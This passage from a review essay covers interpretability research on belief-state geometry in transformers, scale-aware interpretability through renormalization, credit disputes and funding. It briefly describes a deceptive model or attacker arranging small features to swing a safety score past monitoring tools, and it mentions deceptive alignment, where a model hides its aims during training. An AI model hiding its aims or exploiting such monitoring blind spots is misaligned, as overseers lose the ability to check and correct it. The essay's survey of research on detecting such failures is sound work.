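Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a process would contain a linear image of this geometry. A fixed set of weighted sums of its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) would then give the observer's beliefs. A good predictor needs this information but does not have to store it linearly. At a hackathon in 2024, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved one of these prediction tasks perfectly without a linear image. Experiments on trained networks could therefore refute the prediction.

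### The first experiments

Shai and colleagues trained one small transformer on Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. At each position, they recorded 64 activations from the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional plane in which the activations reproduced the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the typical error was around 0.02 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

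With enough activations, regression can find spurious shapes, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and got a similar error on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a blob at the center of the triangle. The shape also emerged gradually during training.

The fractal is striking but inconclusive. In Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief exactly, so a linear map can't distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction. Their other process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states have identical next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the theoretical distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Distances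 between next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31.

In that second network, no single layer contained the geometry. It appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. Their explanation was that, before its final layer, a network can discard distinctions that are irrelevant to the next token. But combining layers also gives the regression more input variables, which makes a good fit easier.

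Shai and colleagues acknowledged that their processes had three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. They also said they had not shown that the network uses the geometry to make its predictions.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer's attention heads process all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out an update that a head can compute in parallel. It starts from the belief an observer would have with no data, then adds a separate correction for each earlier token, calculated as if that token were the only one seen.

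This shortcut is exact for "0, 1" in the table above. For "1, 0" it gives "probabilities" of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, when the true belief is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Later parts of the network have to correct the result.

In transformers trained on Mess3, researchers found a different fractal after the attention step, and the true belief geometry only after the next step. Their theory also predicted how quickly attention should fade with distance. For one setting of the process, each step back multiplies the attention weight by 0.55, so a token five places further back gets about 5% as much weight. The trained network's attention closely followed this curve. This evidence is much more detailed than a regression fit because it concerns how the network builds the shape.

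A larger worry was that a belief over everything a text might be about would need far more dimensions than a network has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested one way around this by running five independent processes together and merging their outputs into a single stream of 432 tokens. Tracking all combinations of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, the network still started with separate beliefs, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later. The experiment used only synthetic data, and the approach would help with real text only if that text also splits into nearly independent parts.

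### Belief states in language models

Nobody knows the hidden states of the process that generates natural text, so researchers have no true geometry to compare with the activations. They have tried three ways to address this problem.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a simplex. He found 13 candidates and tested whether an activation's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. According to the text and the reported scores, five candidates passed at least one version of this test and none of three randomly assembled groups did, though a table caption contradicts this. Only one candidate also steered the model's output better than the best random group. It seemed to track grammatical person, but it passed the prediction test only near the simplex's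 corners, and Levinson considers the interior more informative. He calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden state to ordinary writing. While a language model wrote, he nudged it at every token in one of eight directions, and the active direction occasionally moved to a neighbor on a ring. He then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text. A linear map recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit came from detecting the eight directions rather than from learning how they followed one another. A more impressive result came from a separate test, in which the true order fitted the network's average activations better than any of the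 other 2,519 ways to arrange eight states on a ring.

The third approach uses an existing model but gives it artificial input. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model that read numbers drawn from a normal distribution tracked their mean and variance. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly designed, to generate sequences of 20,000 letters. They gave these to six open models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and linear maps then recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

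The high scores should be discounted somewhat because, in one control, activations from sequences with little or no hidden structure also scored surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models could predict well. The gap between real and control sequences is better evidence than the score itself, and it tended to be larger where theory predicted a larger gap (correlations of 0.59 to 0.86).

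Researchers went beyond the 2024 experiments by changing the model's beliefs. When they replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief, the model's predictions shifted toward what that belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not produce the shift. But every belief contains a next-token prediction, and changing that part alone might have been enough to cause the shift. It is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

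The objection that belief states exist only in toy networks is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. But there is still little evidence for beliefs about the hidden variables of natural text, the kind of beliefs a safety researcher would want to monitor.

### Renormalization and the separation of scales

Renormalization removes detail step by step. For example, in a row of magnets that each point up or down, neighbors might have a correlation of 0.76. If we ignore every second magnet, the remaining neighbors have a correlation of 0.76², or 0.58. Two more rounds bring it to 0.33 and then 0.11. The thinned row obeys the same kind of law as the original, with a weaker influence between neighbors. Physicists call a quantity "irrelevant" at large scales if it shrinks in this way, and "relevant" if it grows.

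The same trick works badly on a two-dimensional grid, which shows that a mathematically valid way of removing detail can be useless. Removing every second magnet still gives an exact description, but distant magnets now influence one another directly, which makes the description harder to use than the original.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want a version of this for neural networks. They already see something similar in sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that are mostly inactive. A small autoencoder may find one feature for scientists, while a larger one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. Existing tools can't measure how much the detail they leave out matters.

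The property they are after is separation of scales. Once we know the coarse features, no change confined to the discarded details should be able to alter a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount. An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose a safety score is

10a + 0.01 · (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀,₀₀₀),

where a and every b is either +1 or −1. If the b's are random, together they typically change the score by about 1, and a accounts for 99% of the variation. Most tools would keep a and drop the rest. But if all the b's line up, they contribute 100, ten times as much as a. A deceptive model, or someone attacking it, might find exactly that arrangement.

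Statistical physics is best at predicting typical behavior, but this guarantee concerns the worst case. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote, saying that a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable and a strict one would be ideal. A probabilistic bound covers random b's but not b's chosen by an adversary, so achieving it would not fully justify the paper's title.

Networks also lack an obvious equivalent of distance. In an image generator that works by removing noise, the noise level is a natural scale. For language models, candidates include text length and the eigenvalues of a kernel, but nobody knows whether they give consistent results. Another danger is that a feature can shrink at every renormalization step and still have a decisive effect on the final behavior. Physicists call such features dangerously irrelevant.

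Greenspan and colleagues propose two research objects for future work. The first is a toy model of renormalization, probably a small network trained on data with a known hierarchy, which researchers could use to test whether the discarded details have bounded influence. The second is a general tool for extracting features from real models at an adjustable scale. They model the pair on Anthropic's 2022 toy model of superposition (the storage of more features than a network has dimensions) and the sparse autoencoders that followed. Aryeh Brill, one of the colleagues, has released code for generating hierarchical data, which would help with the renormalization toy model.

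They write that physics and AI safety "have yet to work together" on this goal. That is true only of this specific goal, since physicists had compared renormalization with deep learning by 2014 and the belief-state program already combines physics with safety research. The paper is also such a collaboration. Half of its twelve authors work at Principles of Intelligence, a safety research organization, and others hold posts in physics institutes. Lucas Teixeira also worked on the 2024 belief-state paper. Another author, Dmitry Vaintrob, is the critic of singular learning theory discussed in the previous section.

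### Citation disputes in interpretability

Both programs entered a field with its own dispute over credit. Interpretability research for AI safety grew partly outside journals, on Anthropic's website and on forums such as LessWrong. The belief-state result also appeared in a forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, before the May 2024 manuscript of the same title.

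In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that safety researchers were too isolated from the rest of the field and had renamed or reinvented existing subjects. He compared their work on superposition with older research on disentanglement, which tries to make each part of a network represent one thing. He also compared reverse engineering a network with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. He compared deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims during training, with trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted by an attacker.

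Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a related complaint in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They describe how a "mechanistic" community formed alongside an older group that presented its research on language models at academic conferences. They say that calling work "mechanistic" is, in the technical sense, a claim about causes inside the network, but that people also use the word to show which community they belong to.

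Activation patching, a standard mechanistic technique, copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Jesse Vig and colleagues used closely related interventions in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, and called their method causal mediation analysis. Kevin Meng and colleagues credited Vig's work when they used the technique in 2022, so the overlap did not always mean a missing citation.

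Casper's examples have reasonable answers. Superposition is a specific claim about how a network fits many features into few dimensions, and a network can mix its features without doing that. Anthropic's superposition paper also discussed older work on compressed sensing and sparse coding. Someone plants a trojan deliberately, whereas deceptive alignment would arise without anyone intending it. By the first section's test, these are related problems, not the same result. But related problems often have related solutions, so readers still lose something if they never hear of the older work.

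The belief-state program uses an update rule that is standard in statistics and control theory, but its new claim is about what trained transformers contain. A similar charge against it would therefore be weak. Piotrowski and colleagues also make the link to control theory explicit in their 2025 paper.

### Why has uptake been limited?

Some researchers have taken up the belief-state program. Jerpelea, at Columbia University, tested its ideas in his own experiment, and three of the six people who wrote the latest language-model study work outside Simplex, the organization Shai and the theoretical physicist Paul Riechers founded to pursue the idea. But the other three work at Simplex, and Levinson had a Simplex scholarship. There is no public evidence that a developer of frontier models uses belief states to monitor a model or decide whether to release it. Scale-aware interpretability has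 not yet produced a tool that anyone could adopt.

Missing proofs are a poor explanation for criticism of the belief-state program. NeurIPS accepted the original paper in 2024 and the language-model study in 2026, and ICML accepted the work on attention in 2025, though none of the three proves that training must produce a linear image. Goldstein's network shows that good prediction does not require one. The follow-up studies raise concerns about artificial data and weak controls instead. The lack of a proof matters more for renormalization, because that approach is meant to provide a guarantee.

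The idea that unfamiliar language has limited the adoption of both programs has some support, mostly from people who use that language. Greenspan and colleagues say that the relevant work is spread over fields with different vocabularies, tools and venues, and that physicists use "field" as loosely as AI researchers use "feature". This probably slows readers down, but it is hard to find anyone who tried to use either program and gave up because of the terminology. Belief states in particular are easy to translate, since anyone who knows Bayes' rule can follow the calculation.

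The best-supported explanation for the limited outside use is the weak link to large models. Shai and colleagues named this as a limitation in 2024, and in August 2026 Jerpelea still wrote that comprehensive demonstrations existed only for toy data. Most later studies try to close this gap, and the results from September 2026 close part of it. If the explanation is right, outside use should now grow, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

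Easier rival methods probably matter too. A sparse autoencoder needs no theory of the hidden process behind a text, and anyone can download one already trained for Google's Gemma models. Levinson and Jerpelea both did so for their belief-state experiments, and Greenspan and colleagues modeled their own tool on sparse autoencoders. This evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers compared the effort the methods require or reported abandoning one for another. The two explanations also overlap, because a method is easier to use if it works on any large model.

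Lack of funding does not explain the limited uptake of belief states, at least recently. The early work had a Lightspeed Grant, and in a comment on Manifund's *Adam Shai* page, Shai reported $30,000 in provisional commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August 2025, Simplex was a grantee of the Astera Institute, according to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam 2025). Astera's *Research Scientist* advertisement, for a post at Simplex, puts the institute's endowment at more than $3 billion, though this does not show how much Simplex receives.

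Balcells and colleagues also thank the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose grant came through its Alignment Project with money from OpenAI. AISI put the project's total support for alignment research at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI's money shows that a leading laboratory was willing to pay for the research, but not that it used the research.

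Newcomers can also enter this research through MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers, which lists a stream led by Riechers and Shai. One of the 2026 language-model study's first authors did the work as a MATS fellow. The funding for scale-aware interpretability is less clear. Principles of Intelligence employs several of the people involved, but that does not show whether the agenda has enough money to build either of the two objects it proposes.
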